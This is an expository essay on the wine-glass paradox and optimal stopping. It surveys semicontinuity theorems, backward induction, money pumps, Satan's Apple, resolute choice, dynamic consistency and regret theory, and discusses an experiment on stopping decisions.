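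In continuous time, upper semicontinuity returns in a probabilistic form. Kobylanski and Quenez (2010), in *Optimal stopping time problem in a general framework*, consider nonnegative rewards over a fixed period and assume that the highest achievable expected reward is finite. They call a reward *right upper semicontinuous in expectation* if, whenever a sequence of stopping times decreases to a limit, the expected reward at the limit is at least as high as the values that the expected rewards approach. The left version concerns sequences that increase to a limit. For a deterministic reward, the two conditions together are equivalent to ordinary upper semicontinuity.

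Their first theorem needs only the right-hand version of the condition. It shows that, for any fraction λ below 1, such as 0.99, stopping as soon as the reward is at least λ times the Snell envelope gives an expected reward of at least λ times the least upper bound over all stopping times. Nearly optimal stopping times exist whenever that bound is finite, but the theorem gives a definite rule for finding one. Their second theorem also assumes the left-hand version and concludes that an optimal stopping time exists. The earliest is the first moment at which the reward equals the envelope, and the nearly optimal times approach it as λ rises to 1.

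The model glass satisfies the right condition and violates the left one. If the level rises steadily from 0 to 1, the envelope is 1 at every moment before the brim and 0 at the brim. The rule with λ = 0.99 stops the waiter at 0.99 of a glass, and the rule with λ = 0.999 stops him at 0.999. As λ rises to 1, the stopping point approaches the full glass, which is the worst outcome apart from an empty one. The formula for the optimal time, if applied without checking its assumption, also gives the full glass, because the reward equals the envelope only there, where both are 0.

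The main results of this kind are older. *On Lenglart's Theory of Meyer-sigma-fields and El Karoui's Theory of Optimal Stopping* (Bank and Besslich, 2018) restates a 1981 theorem by Nicole El Karoui. The theorem assumes that the reward is non-negative and "of class (D)", which roughly means that rare, enormous rewards contribute very little to the expected value under any stopping time. If the reward is also upper semicontinuous in time from both sides in every random outcome, it is optimal to stop when the reward first equals its Snell envelope. A second version requires upper semicontinuity only in expectation. El Karoui derived it from the first version and a 1977 result by Bismut and Skalli, but Bank and Besslich found a gap in the derivation and repaired it.

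The gap arises because not every drop is foreseeable. For rewards of this class, Bismut and Skalli proved that upper semicontinuity in expectation is equivalent to two conditions. The reward must be upper semicontinuous from the right, and just before any foreseeable moment, the expected reward at that moment must be at least as high as the values the reward has been approaching. The second condition allows some drops. Suppose the waiter tosses a coin as the wine reaches the brim, and the full glass is worth 0 on heads and 2.2 on tails. On heads, the drinker's utility falls from almost 1 to 0. But just before the toss, her expected utility from a full glass is 1.1, so letting the glass fill is optimal.

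A drop that nobody can see coming also leaves a best place to stop. Suppose a glass filled to level t is worth t, even at the brim, where t = 1, but the glass may crack at any moment during filling and leave the drinker with nothing. If it cracks at a constant average rate of 2 per filling time, it survives to level t with probability e^(−2t). Stopping at t is then worth t × e^(−2t) on average, which is highest at t = ½. The drop in the model glass leaves her no best place to stop because she knows exactly where it is and can get as close to it as she likes.

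There may be no best place to stop even when the quantity changes randomly. *On the Optimal Stopping of a One-dimensional Diffusion* (Lamberton and Zervos, 2012) gives an example close to a random version of the model glass. A quantity moves along a continuous random path and stays at 0 if it gets there. With one choice of constants, the reward for stopping at a level x above 0 is e^(−2x), which rises towards 1 as x falls towards 0. Stopping at 0 earns nothing, and later rewards count for less. From a start at 1, waiting until the quantity falls to 0.1 is worth 0.333, and waiting until 0.01 is worth 0.364. Lower stopping levels bring the value closer to the upper bound of 0.368, but waiting until 0 is worth nothing, so there is no optimal stopping time.

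In another example the jump goes upwards, as with the free dessert. The reward is 0 at levels up to and including 0, 1 above 0 and up to and including 1, and 2 above 1. A player starting at 0.5 can stop at once and get 1, and the best achievable value is about 1.33. The usual rule is to wait until the reward equals the value of the problem, which first happens above 1. But the random path is still exactly at 1 at the moment it begins to exceed 1, so the rule collects only 1, and the delay reduces its worth to about 0.61, less than the player would get by stopping at once.

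Lamberton and Zervos also give an example of a continuous reward with no optimal stopping time, because the range is unlimited and waiting for a more extreme level is always better. General theorems therefore need conditions on growth as well as on jumps. Lamberton and Zervos point out that Peskir and Shiryaev assume in one theorem that an optimal stopping time exists and give a sufficient condition for this in another. *Optimal stopping with f-expectations* (2016) extends the semicontinuity approach from ordinary expected value to a nonlinear way of evaluating uncertain rewards.

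El Karoui also found a way to do without semicontinuity, by giving the player more options. As Bank and Besslich explain, her *divided stopping times* let the player collect the reward at a given moment or the highest value it approaches just before or just after that moment. If the reward is non-negative and of class (D), this relaxed problem always has a solution. In the model glass, the solution is to stop "just before" the brim and receive utility 1, although no actual amount of wine matches that description.

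## Whether a drinker who looks ahead lets the glass fill

According to the second premise of the wine-glass argument, the drinker keeps quiet at every instant because a little more wine would be better. But she knows her own preferences and can foresee the wine reaching the brim. Whether she lets the glass fill depends on how many chances she has to stop the waiter and whether she takes her later choices into account.

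### When the number of pours is finite

Suppose that the waiter fills the model glass in n equal pours, where n is at least 2, and that the drinker can stop him before any of them. She can use *backward induction*, which means predicting her later choices, starting from the last, and using those predictions to choose now. Her last choice comes after n − 1 pours. Stopping then would give her utility 1 − 1/n, and letting him pour would give her a full glass and utility 0, so she would stop. One pour earlier, the glass is 1 − 2/n full. She predicts that letting him pour will leave her with 1 − 1/n, so she lets him. The same reasoning applies to every earlier pour. She ends with utility 1 − 1/n, the most that any plan could give her, which is 0.99 for a hundred pours and 0.999 for a thousand.

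Some philosophers distrust backward induction because, as Gustafsson explains, it can require an agent to trust her own future rationality even at decisions she could reach only by choosing irrationally. This problem does not arise for the drinker. She reaches each decision by letting the waiter pour, and backward induction recommends letting him pour at every decision before the last. She therefore never has to predict what she would do after a mistake.

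She doesn't need to look far ahead to avoid filling the glass. *Myopic choice* means treating each decision as if it were the last. A myopic drinker compares the wine she has with the wine she would have after one more pour. Each pour is an improvement until the glass holds n − 1 pours. The next pour would fill the glass, so she stops. She ends up with the same n − 1 pours as the drinker who uses backward induction.

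Circular preferences, like those of the woman choosing pizza, are much more dangerous. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, she holds a mushroom slice and a trader makes her up to three offers, leaving as soon as she accepts one. He offers first to go away for a penny, then to swap her slice for onion, then to swap it for pineapple. At the last offer she would take the pineapple, which she prefers to mushroom. At the second she would take the onion, because she prefers it to the pineapple she would otherwise get. So at the start she is choosing between onion and a mushroom slice that costs her a penny. She likes mushroom better than onion, so she pays. She knows everything in advance and looks ahead at every step, yet she pays for a slice she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

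The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a case that looks more like the wine glass, Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body and has settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next setting to the one he is on. Yet despite the money, he prefers setting 0 to setting 1000, which is excruciating. If he chooses myopically, he reaches setting 1000 after a thousand steps. His preferences are circular, like the pizza customer's, whereas the drinker can rank every level of wine against every other. When she has finitely many chances to stop, she can avoid the drop at the brim by giving up at most the last pour.

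### When there is no next instant

In the original story, the wine flows continuously and the drinker can speak at any moment. There is no next level for her to consider, so "a little more" has no fixed size.

Whether she fills the glass depends on how far ahead she looks. If she always compares the present level with the level one hundredth of a glass higher, she stops the waiter at 0.99, because the higher level is then a full glass. More generally, a drinker who looks ahead by a fixed amount ε stops at 1 − ε. To fill the glass, she has to look less and less far ahead as the wine rises. If she always looks ahead by half the remaining space, then at 0.99 she considers 0.995, at 0.995 she considers 0.9975, and she never considers a full glass. She will also fill it if she considers only the rate at which her utility is changing, because that rate is the same at every level below the brim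 and so doesn't reveal the drop ahead.

At every level below the brim, some further increase would please the drinker, but no single size of increase would please her at every level. The argument works only if she acts on the first fact and ignores the second.

There is also a dispute about whether choosing at every instant makes sense. Suppose she signals to the waiter with a card, green for "go on" and red for "stop". She starts with green, and her rule is to show whichever colour she was showing just before. If she made a series of separate decisions, this rule would keep the card green throughout. In continuous time, she also follows the rule if she shows green until the glass is half full and red at every later instant, because there is no first red instant, and just before each one she was already showing red. She could also switch at any other level without breaking the rule, so an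 instruction for every instant may still not determine what happens.

The economists Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe addressed this problem in a 1989 paper on games in continuous time. They treated continuous time as the limit of separate decisions on finer and finer grids, and allowed only strategies whose outcomes approach the same limit however the grid is refined. Keeping quiet at every level below the brim passes this test, because it fills the glass on every grid. Stopping at 0.99 also passes, since on a fine grid she stops at 0.99 or very soon after. But the strategy given by backward induction, which is to stop one step before the brim on each grid, has no counterpart in continuous time. As the grid gets finer, her stopping points approach a full glass and her utility approaches 1, but no instant in a continuous pour is "one step before the brim".

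So the rule in the second premise is definite, but it is doubtful whether anyone could arrive at it by making a separate decision at every instant. This doubt does not defeat the argument, because the argument can be restated without continuous time. Suppose the waiter again fills half the remaining space with each pour, and each pour takes half as long as the one before. The drinker then makes a sequence of separate decisions, each followed by another. The glass is full within a finite time, and there is still no last decision from which backward induction could start.

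### Wine that improves for ever

The philosopher John Pollock described a very similar problem in 1983. A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad. In the passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), Pollock imagines a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving for ever, and asks when we should drink it. Whatever day the owner chooses, the next day would be better, but if she always waits she will never drink it.

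With a change of scale, this becomes the model glass. Suppose that the wine is worth 1 − e^(−τ) to her if she opens it after τ years, and that never opening it is worth 0. Let

x = 1 − e^(−τ).

As the years pass, x rises from 0 towards 1. Opening the bottle at x is worth x, and never opening it corresponds to x = 1, which is worth 0. After one year x is about 0.63, after five years 0.993, and after ten years 0.99995. If the wine improved by one unit every year, its value would be −ln(1 − x), which also keeps rising as x approaches 1 but has no upper bound.

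The owner's preferences seem reasonable. She likes better wine, and she wants to drink it at some point. Her utility has no jump at any finite waiting time and drops only between a very long wait and an endless one. To remove that drop, she would have to value never drinking the wine as highly as drinking an almost perfect wine. If the drinker's preferences are irrational and the owner's are not, they must differ in some relevant way.

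One difference is that the glass fills in finite time. The LessWrong remark relies on the drinker's disappointment at the instant the glass is full, whereas the owner never reaches an instant when all her chances are gone. But this seems a weak reason to call only one of them irrational. If the owner could foresee that she would never open the bottle, she would have just as much reason to object as the drinker.

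The drop can also come from outside the drinker's preferences. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a bank that offers a man ten numbered roubles at 12:00 on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. It makes the same kind of offer at 12:30, at 12:45 and so on, infinitely many times before 1:00. Each offer leaves him nine roubles richer. But if he accepts them all, he has nothing at 1:00, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and every other rouble in its turn. Making his utility a continuous function of money would not protect him, because the amount of money itself jumps from larger and larger sums to nothing.

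### Satan's Apple and the power to bind oneself

Arntzenius and colleagues base their diagnosis on a puzzle they call Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she has to leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. She wants above all to stay, and then to have as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she should take piece 1 whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple by taking piece 1 and can still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and might as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

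If Eve chooses the whole set of pieces in a single decision, Satan is wrong to infer that she should take every piece because each piece is worth taking. In finite cases such inferences are sound. Suppose someone chooses an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and her green trousers improve every combination of other clothes. Some outfit is best, and it must include the green trousers, since otherwise adding them would improve it. Eve has no best set of pieces, so this proof does not apply to her. Taking every piece is worse than taking none. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not always require the dominant option, meaning the one that is better whatever else one does. They advise Eve to take some very large finite number of pieces.

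The puzzle is harder if she decides on one piece at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself to a plan, she can commit to taking only the first million pieces. If she can't, what she should do depends on how she expects each choice to influence later ones. If she thinks that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, Satan's reasoning is correct at every step, and Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece.

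They make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with an infinite team of advisers, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 cares only about Eve's interests and knows that his advice will not affect what the others say, so he should tell her to take piece 37. Every other adviser is in the same position, so together they get her thrown out of the Garden, although none has made a mistake.

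Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Eve loses the Garden because she cannot bind herself, and that this inability is not a failure of rationality. Philosophers already knew that binding helps people who expect temptation to change their values, as Ulysses did when he sailed towards the Sirens, but Eve needs it even though her values never change. Arntzenius and colleagues also reject the reply that her sequence of choices is irrational although each choice is rational. They argue that people face particular decisions at particular times, and that a rule that applied only to whole sequences could not motivate anyone.

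If the same is true of the drinker, the fifth premise of the wine-glass argument is false. She would end up with a full glass that she did not want and could have foreseen, but this would not be due to a fault in her preferences.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that the defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected. One reason to doubt it is that it would also excuse the woman in the Upfront Money Pump. If she could bind herself, she could commit to refusing all three offers and keep both her slice and her penny. If being unable to bind oneself excuses such losses, nobody can use money pumps to show that circular preferences are irrational. Gustafsson considers the related objection that she cannot secure the free slice because she cannot make her later self refuse. He replies that the circular structure of her own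 preferences prevents her from securing it. One could say something similar about the drinker, who cannot count on herself to stop because she always wants a little more, but one could say it equally about the owner of the EverBetter Wine.

Another, more important difference between Satan's Apple and the wine glass is that Satan offers Eve the next piece even if she refuses one, whereas the waiter leaves once the drinker says "stop".

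### When one refusal ends the offers

In Gustafsson's Infinite Money Pump, an agent starts with some possession, A. A trader offers to swap it for A⁺, which is A with some extra money, then A⁺ for A⁺⁺, which has even more money, and so on without end. As with the glass, a single refusal is final, and the agent keeps what she has at that point. If she accepts every offer, however, she has to return all the money and make an additional payment, which leaves her with A⁻, which is A with less money than she began with.

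| Puzzle | Result of one more step | Result of every step | Does one refusal end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model glass | A little more wine | A full glass | Yes |
| EverBetter Wine | Slightly better wine | The owner never drinks it | Yes |
| Satan's Apple | One more piece of apple | Eve has to leave the Garden | No |
| Infinite Money Pump | A little more money | A net loss | Yes |

Some philosophers use cases like this to object that money-pump arguments prove too much. The agent in the Infinite Money Pump merely prefers more money to less, yet she seems bound to accept each trade and end up worse off. Gustafsson answers with a proof by contradiction. Suppose that rationality requires her to accept every trade. Then at the first offer she can predict that she will accept all the later ones. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave her with A⁻, while refusing it would leave her with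 A, which she prefers. So accepting it is irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Rationality therefore cannot require her to accept every trade. The proof does not need a last trade, so it avoids the usual difficulty of applying backward induction to an endless sequence.

She might still be rationally permitted to accept every trade, even if she isn't required to. To exclude this, Gustafsson uses a stronger principle, *preventative backward induction*. It forbids choosing X over Y if X could lead, through rationally permitted later choices, to an outcome worse than any that Y could rationally lead to. If accepting every trade were permitted, accepting the first could lead through permitted choices to A⁻, while refusing it would give A. So accepting the first trade would be forbidden after all.

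The proof also applies to the glass. Suppose that rationality requires the drinker to stay quiet at every level. When the glass is half full, she can predict that she will stay quiet until it is full. She gets utility 0.5 if she says "stop" and 0 if she doesn't, so she should say "stop". The same argument works at any level above zero, whether the wine arrives in ever smaller pours or continuously.

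Looking ahead does not work for Eve. If she predicts that she will take every later piece, she will have to leave the Garden whatever she does about piece 1, so she should still take it. This helps to explain why the two accounts disagree. Gustafsson says that Arntzenius and colleagues are committed to the view that an agent who cannot bind herself or influence her later choices should accept all the trades. But the dominance reasoning that traps Eve does not apply to the Infinite Money Pump or the wine glass. For the drinker, keeping quiet does not dominate stopping, because it is better if she will stop later, before the brim, and worse if she will never stop.

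Arntzenius and colleagues recognise that this kind of detail matters. In another of their puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven in return for one more day in Hell. God repeats the offer every evening, and the man always accepts, so he stays in Hell for ever. They point out that the story leaves out what happens if he declines, and that without this nobody can tell which offers he should accept.

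### What she should do instead

Gustafsson's proof shows that the drinker need not let the glass fill, but it does not settle when she should stop, and the same method raises a problem for every definite answer. Suppose the waiter fills half the remaining space each time, and the drinker will make the best choice at her next opportunity. She will then get at least as much utility as she would by stopping at that point, which is more than she would get by stopping now. So she should let him pour again. But the same reasoning applies after every pour, so she never stops him and ends with a full glass, which is not what the best choice would give her. Therefore, no plan consists entirely of choices that are best given a correct prediction of the later ones. Randomising doesn't help, because the argument also applies to the expected utility of her next choice.

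Gustafsson sketches a solution in which the agent discards any reason for choosing that she would no longer find compelling at the decisions it led her to, then acts on the best of those that remain. Any reason for accepting exactly a hundred trades would be arbitrary, and she would no longer find it compelling when the time came to stop. He concludes that she should walk away with A. His rule does not always favor leaving at the first opportunity, however. In a variation, the trader begins by offering to go away for a payment slightly smaller than her loss from accepting every trade. Gustafsson says that she should refuse to pay and then refuse the trades, because otherwise she would be paying for what she could keep for free.

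Walking away with A is reasonable if A is a comfortable position, but in the model glass, A is an empty glass. If the drinker followed this advice, she would refuse all wine and end with utility 0, the same as if she had let the glass fill, and surely she can do better.

She can stop before the glass is full if she will settle for slightly less than the best possible result. Suppose she is content once any further gain would be less than 0.01. She then keeps quiet at every level below 0.99 and says "stop" at any level from 0.99 upwards. With the waiter who halves the remaining space, she stops after seven pours, when the glass is 127/128 full. She does not have to remember an earlier decision or bind herself in advance, because under the same rule she would also stop at every later level. Any small figure would do in place of 0.01.

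Chance offers another way. Gustafsson mentions the possibility of refusing each trade with some small fixed probability, which makes it certain that one will eventually walk away. Suppose the drinker stops after each pour with probability p. Her expected utility is then

p × ½ + p(1 − p) × ¾ + p(1 − p)² × ⅞ + … = 1/(1 + p).

This is 0.91 if p is a tenth and 0.99 if p is a hundredth. She can make p as small as she likes, but if she makes it zero she gets nothing. Gustafsson worries that when she finally rolls the result that means she should stop, she may be tempted to roll again.

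Tiny chances of speaking save the drinker because speaking once is enough. Eve has to resist infinitely many times, so even tiny chances of giving in would ruin her. In a footnote crediting the philosopher Jamie Dreier, Arntzenius and colleagues note that if Eve still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many.

### Losing a benefit and being exploited

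Whenever the agent in the Infinite Money Pump stops trading, she could have had more money by accepting one more trade and stopping then. Gustafsson calls this forgoing a sure benefit. If it were a sign of irrationality, it would be irrational to prefer more money to less. He therefore distinguishes it from being exploitable, which means paying for something one could have kept for free, and claims only that exploitability is a sign of irrationality. When there are infinitely many options, clearly rational preferences can force an agent to forgo a benefit, even if she chooses among them all at once, but they do not force her to let someone exploit her.

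By this standard, the drinker's preferences are acceptable. If she stops at 0.99, she misses out on a little wine, as she would wherever she stopped. Letting the glass fill would be much worse, but it would leave her no worse off than before the waiter came, so it is doubtful that anyone would have exploited her. The story would be closer to the Infinite Money Pump if a full glass also ruined her dress and had utility −0.1, which would leave her worse off than if she had refused the first drop. In either version, Gustafsson's proof shows that her preferences do not require her to let the glass fill.

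A drinker who lets the glass fill when she could have had 0.99 has lost nearly everything the evening had to offer. This does not restore the wine-glass argument, because she could have avoided nearly all of that loss without changing her preferences. Still, one may doubt that so much should depend on where she started. The pizza customer has lost only a penny, so judged by the size of the loss, the drinker has done worse, although nobody exploited her.

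### Keeping to a plan

The drinker might also decide beforehand to stop at 0.99 and then do it. *Resolute choice* means keeping to a plan that one now prefers to drop. When the wine reaches 0.99, she would like slightly more, but she says "stop" because that was the plan, and she gets utility 0.99. Gustafsson contrasts this with *naive choice*, in which an agent picks a good plan without considering whether she will later depart from it. A naive drinker also plans to stop at 0.99, but when she gets there, she prefers another plan still open to her, stopping at 0.999, and adopts it instead. If she revises her plan this way every time, she ends with a full glass.

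Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments. On the simplest account, the drinker acts against her preference. He objects that her preferences already include everything she cares about, so if she would rather go on, all things considered, stopping is irrational. She could reply that the plan is saving her from a full glass. Gustafsson answers this kind of defence by saying that a good reason for adopting a plan may no longer hold when one wants to abandon it, since the alternative to following it is no longer what would have happened without the plan.

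She might change her preferences when she makes the plan, so that at 0.99 she no longer wants more. But if she has to acquire new preferences to avoid disaster, that suggests something was wrong with the old ones. On another account, making the plan removes her ability to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since she could obviously still keep quiet. She could arrange for the waiter to leave at 0.99 whatever she says, as Odysseus had his men tie him to the mast, but the original problem does not include that option. Even if it did, the option's drawbacks might outweigh its benefits.

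Perhaps the drinker likes sticking to plans. Some defenders of resolute choice describe this as a higher-order preference for steadfastness, but Gustafsson says her overall preferences should already include it. Others include it in the outcomes, so that 0.99 of a glass as planned is a different outcome from 0.99 of a glass by chance. He replies that having once adopted a plan is no reason to care about it for its own sake. On the third account, she follows the plan only as long as she doesn't prefer to abandon it, which doesn't help her if she prefers to go on when the wine reaches 0.99.

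The objection to acting against one's preference is much weaker when there are infinitely many options. Gustafsson says in a footnote that the objection seems to hold at least if the number of options is finite. Wherever the drinker stopped, she would prefer a higher level, so that preference cannot show that stopping was irrational.

She may not even prefer to abandon the plan once she considers what would follow. At 0.99 she cannot choose 0.999 directly. She can only keep quiet and rely on herself to speak later. If the prospect of a little more wine makes her give up the plan to stop at 0.99, it will also make her give up a plan to stop at 0.999. So she has good reason to expect that abandoning the plan would lead to a full glass, and in that case she prefers to keep to it. This defence relies on her view of her own character, and someone confident of stopping at the next good moment would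 not find it convincing. But the philosopher Alexander Pruss also thinks that choosing a strategy and sticking to it no matter what is a good way to handle paradoxes like Satan's Apple.

She might also be unable to make such a plan sincerely. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day, and they can keep the money without drinking it. Forming the intention is hard because they know that by the afternoon they will have no reason to drink the toxin. The drinker might find it equally hard to intend to stop at 0.99 if she knew that she would want to go on. But stopping at 0.99 gives her almost all the wine she wants and removes the danger of a full glass, while drinking the toxin would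 only make someone ill. She therefore has a reason to carry out her plan when the time comes, even though she would have a similar reason to stop slightly later.

A drinker who lets the glass fill must therefore either follow the slope of her utility without looking ahead, or expect at every instant that she will speak up later and be wrong every time. In the second case, she could have worked out from her own preferences that she would not speak up, and foreseeing this would have given her a reason to stop at once. Either habit would also keep the owner of the EverBetter Wine from ever opening her bottle, although there is nothing wrong with her taste in wine.

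## Whether dynamic consistency requires continuity

Suppose a drinker plans to stop the waiter at 0.99 of a glass, but at 0.99 decides to let him pour a little longer. Economists often criticise such people for having preferences that are not dynamically consistent. Preferences are *dynamically consistent* if a plan that seems best to an agent at the start still seems best to her at each later point she reaches by following it. If a jump in utility always led to violations of this condition, the wine-glass argument would have a firmer basis than the drinker's disappointment.

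### A true reversal of preference

The economist Robert Strotz analysed violations of dynamic consistency in a 1955 paper on how people discount the future. Suppose someone values a reward of size r that is d days away at r/(1 + d). A restaurant offers her either a glass of wine on Friday, worth 10 to her when she drinks it, or a better one on Saturday, worth 15.

| Day | Value of Friday's glass | Value of Saturday's glass |
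|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10/5 = 2 | 15/6 = 2.5 |
| Thursday | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 |
| Friday | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

On Monday she plans to pass up Friday's glass and wait for Saturday's better wine. By Thursday she is indifferent, and on Friday she prefers the glass she can have at once. If each day of delay reduced the value by the same proportion, say a fifth, Saturday's glass would always be worth 1.2 times as much as Friday's and she would never change her mind. Strotz showed that, when the discount depends only on the length of the delay, only a constant rate avoids reversals.

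The formula r/(1 + d) varies smoothly with the size of the reward and with the delay, so continuity does not guarantee dynamic consistency.

No such reversal happens in the model glass. The drinker ranks 0.999 of a glass above 0.99, and 0.99 above a full glass, both before the waiter starts pouring and when the wine reaches 0.99. If she then abandons her plan, she does so for a reason she already had when she made the plan. Her case also differs from that of Odysseus and the Sirens, which Strotz and several later writers treated as an example of changing tastes, as Hammond (2025) points out in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*.

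An agent with a fixed ranking of final amounts will never come to prefer abandoning a plan that was best at the start. Any amount she can still reach partway through the plan is one she could have planned for at the start. If she now prefers one of those amounts to the one her plan leads to, she preferred it at the start too, so her plan was not best. The same holds when chance is involved, provided she maximises expected utility. If, at a point she reaches with probability p, another way of continuing would have an expected utility higher by g, then including it in the original plan would have raised that plan's expected utility by p × g. Neither argument assumes anything about the shape of the utility function.

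A drinker whose utility jumps can therefore be consistent. If she minds only overflow, she plans to stop when the glass is exactly full, and she still wants to stop when it is. In the model glass with ten pours, she plans to stop after the ninth and never has a reason to change her plan.

When the wine flows continuously, the drinker in the model glass satisfies the condition trivially, because no plan is best at the start and so no plan can later cease to be best. No plan becomes best when the glass is half full or 0.99 full, either. However, a plan that is good enough can remain good enough. If she is content with anything within 0.01 of the upper bound, stopping at 0.995 is good enough at the start and remains so until the wine reaches 0.995, because the upper bound is still 1.

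The naive drinker's plans can change even though her preferences don't. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, lets an agent make a new plan at every decision, and calls planned behaviour dynamically consistent if each new plan is what remains of the original one. The naive drinker fails this test when she replaces her plan to stop at 0.99 with a plan to stop at 0.999. Hammond does not think this matters much, because an agent carries out only the first move of her current plan. He therefore defines actual behaviour at each decision without referring to earlier intentions, which makes it consistent "by construction". The naive drinker's actual behaviour is to keep quiet at every level. To criticise it, one has to look at where it leads and whether she has reason to regret it.

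### What the drinker might regret

In the original remark on LessWrong, the drinker feels disappointed the instant the glass is full. That could mean several things.

She may wish that she had not let the glass fill. This kind of regret interests Hammond, who wants to exclude mistakes that the agent could have recognised in advance. Someone who loses a sensible bet may also wish she had not made it, but Hammond does not count this as regrettable in his sense, because she could not have known that she would lose. He illustrates the kind of mistake he means with Leonard Savage's story about a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Ordering it with a radio would raise the price to $2,228.41, which seems a trifling difference. The man then reflects that he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, and realises he has made an error. Savage told the story to explain why he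 had come to see his own preferences as mistaken in a problem like the one about $1 million and $5 million.

A drinker who stops at 0.99 may instead wish that she had stopped slightly later. Suppose that she stops at 0.995 the next evening, at 0.9975 the evening after, and so on, halving the gap to 1 each time. She will have the same complaint every evening, although the wine she misses over all the evenings adds up to only 0.02 of a glass.

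The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Hammond quotes, has proposed a definition of irrationality that seems to cover this case. Behavior is irrational for someone if, after seeing an analysis of her choices, she would like to change her decision or to choose differently in similar circumstances in future. Taken literally, this makes the drinker irrational wherever she stops. But she would also learn from the analysis that every other stopping point has the same defect. Gilboa describes his definition as based on regret or embarrassment, and it is not clear that someone who understood this would be embarrassed.

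Regret can also be a painful feeling that affects what an outcome is worth. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built a theory of choice on this idea in 1982. Under regret theory, as *Regret in One-Shot and Recurrent Decisions* (2016) explains, people derive utility both from the outcome of what they chose and from what would otherwise have happened. In a simple version, the drinker loses κ times the difference between the most she could have had and what she gets. Since she could have come as close to 1 as she liked, stopping at x is worth

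x − κ(1 − x),

and a full glass is worth −κ. If κ is 0.5, then 0.9 of a glass is worth 0.85, 0.99 is worth 0.985, and a full glass is worth −0.5. The prospect of regret gives her a stronger reason not to let the glass fill, but the value still rises all the way to the brim, so it doesn't tell her where to stop.

### An experiment on regret and stopping

Viefers and Strack (2014), in *Too Proud to Stop*, tested whether regret affects when people stop. Forty-four students in Berlin each played 65 rounds of a game in which they owned a fictitious stock. The price began at 40 and changed twice a second. Each time, it was multiplied by 1.06 with probability 52% and otherwise divided by 1.06. Each tick also had a 0.7% chance of ending the round and leaving the stock worthless. A player who sold before then scored the sale price minus 40. Each player earned 10 euros plus 15 cents per point from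 one randomly chosen round.

Under fairly general assumptions, someone who maximises expected utility chooses a price and sells the first time the stock reaches it. For a risk-neutral player, that price is 128.3. She never sells at a price she has already turned down.

A player who feels regret about the highest price so far would also plan to sell the first time the stock reached some level. She would behave differently from an expected-utility maximiser only after they failed to follow the plan. Suppose both meant to sell at 100, hesitated, and watched the price rise to 112 and fall back to 100. The expected-utility maximiser sells, while the regretful player waits for the price to return to 112, unless it is already so high that she would sell even without regret. If she also regretted missing prices that came after her sale, she would behave exactly like an expected-utility maximiser.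 The highest price of the whole round does not depend on when she sells, so this regret would reduce the expected value of every strategy by the same amount.

In 1,581 of the 2,860 rounds, the stock became worthless before the player sold. The other 1,279 rounds ended in a sale, and only 326 of those sales, about a quarter, were at a price the player was seeing for the first time. Another 205 were at the round's peak price after the stock had already reached it earlier, and 748 were below the peak. Every player's highest and lowest selling prices were at least 50 points apart, yet players seldom sold more than two or three ticks below the peak.

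Slow reactions could explain part of this pattern, since the price moved every half second. Viefers and Strack therefore fitted a model that allows for inattention and random error, both with and without regret, and penalised the regret version for its extra parameter. The regret version did better for 22 of the 44 players. The published version of the paper, *Too Proud to Stop* (Strack and Viefers, 2021), concludes that many subjects are reluctant to stop below the past peak. The result supports "many", but ordinary expected utility with errors better describes the other half of the players. *Regret in One-Shot and Recurrent Decisions* also warns that regret theory's predictions for repeated decisions are far from clear, because the regret people anticipate interacts with the regret they have already felt.

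The experiment shows that people often fail to follow a consistent stopping rule when the reward has no jump. We can't infer from it what people would do with a waiter, because the level of the wine never falls, so there is never a past peak to wait for.

With slightly different numbers, the game would have had the same trap as the wine glass. The price rises by 0.4% per tick on average, which is less than the 0.7% chance of losing everything. If that chance were 0.3%, waiting one more tick would improve the expected score at every price. A player who maximised her expected score would then never sell and would eventually end the round with nothing, even though her utility would be a straight line with no jump. Viefers and Strack exclude such cases by assumption because no optimal strategy exists in them.

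### Avoiding regret in finite decision trees

Hammond's 2022 paper describes exactly what someone's preferences must be like for her to avoid regrettable mistakes. He begins with decision trees that have finitely many nodes. At some nodes the agent chooses the next step. At others the next step is random, with known, positive probabilities, or depends on an uncertain event, such as a horse race, with no given probabilities. Each path ends in an outcome, which may itself be a lottery.

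He then introduces a *regret function*, which takes any finite menu of outcomes and picks out the regrettable ones. It may pick out none, but never the whole menu. He defines preference using menus of two, so that the agent prefers y to z if z is regrettable when y is the only alternative.

Finally, Hammond considers all finite trees together, including the part of each tree that remains at every later node. He calls preferences *prerational* if some pattern of behaviour leads, in each of these trees, to exactly the available outcomes that are not regrettable.

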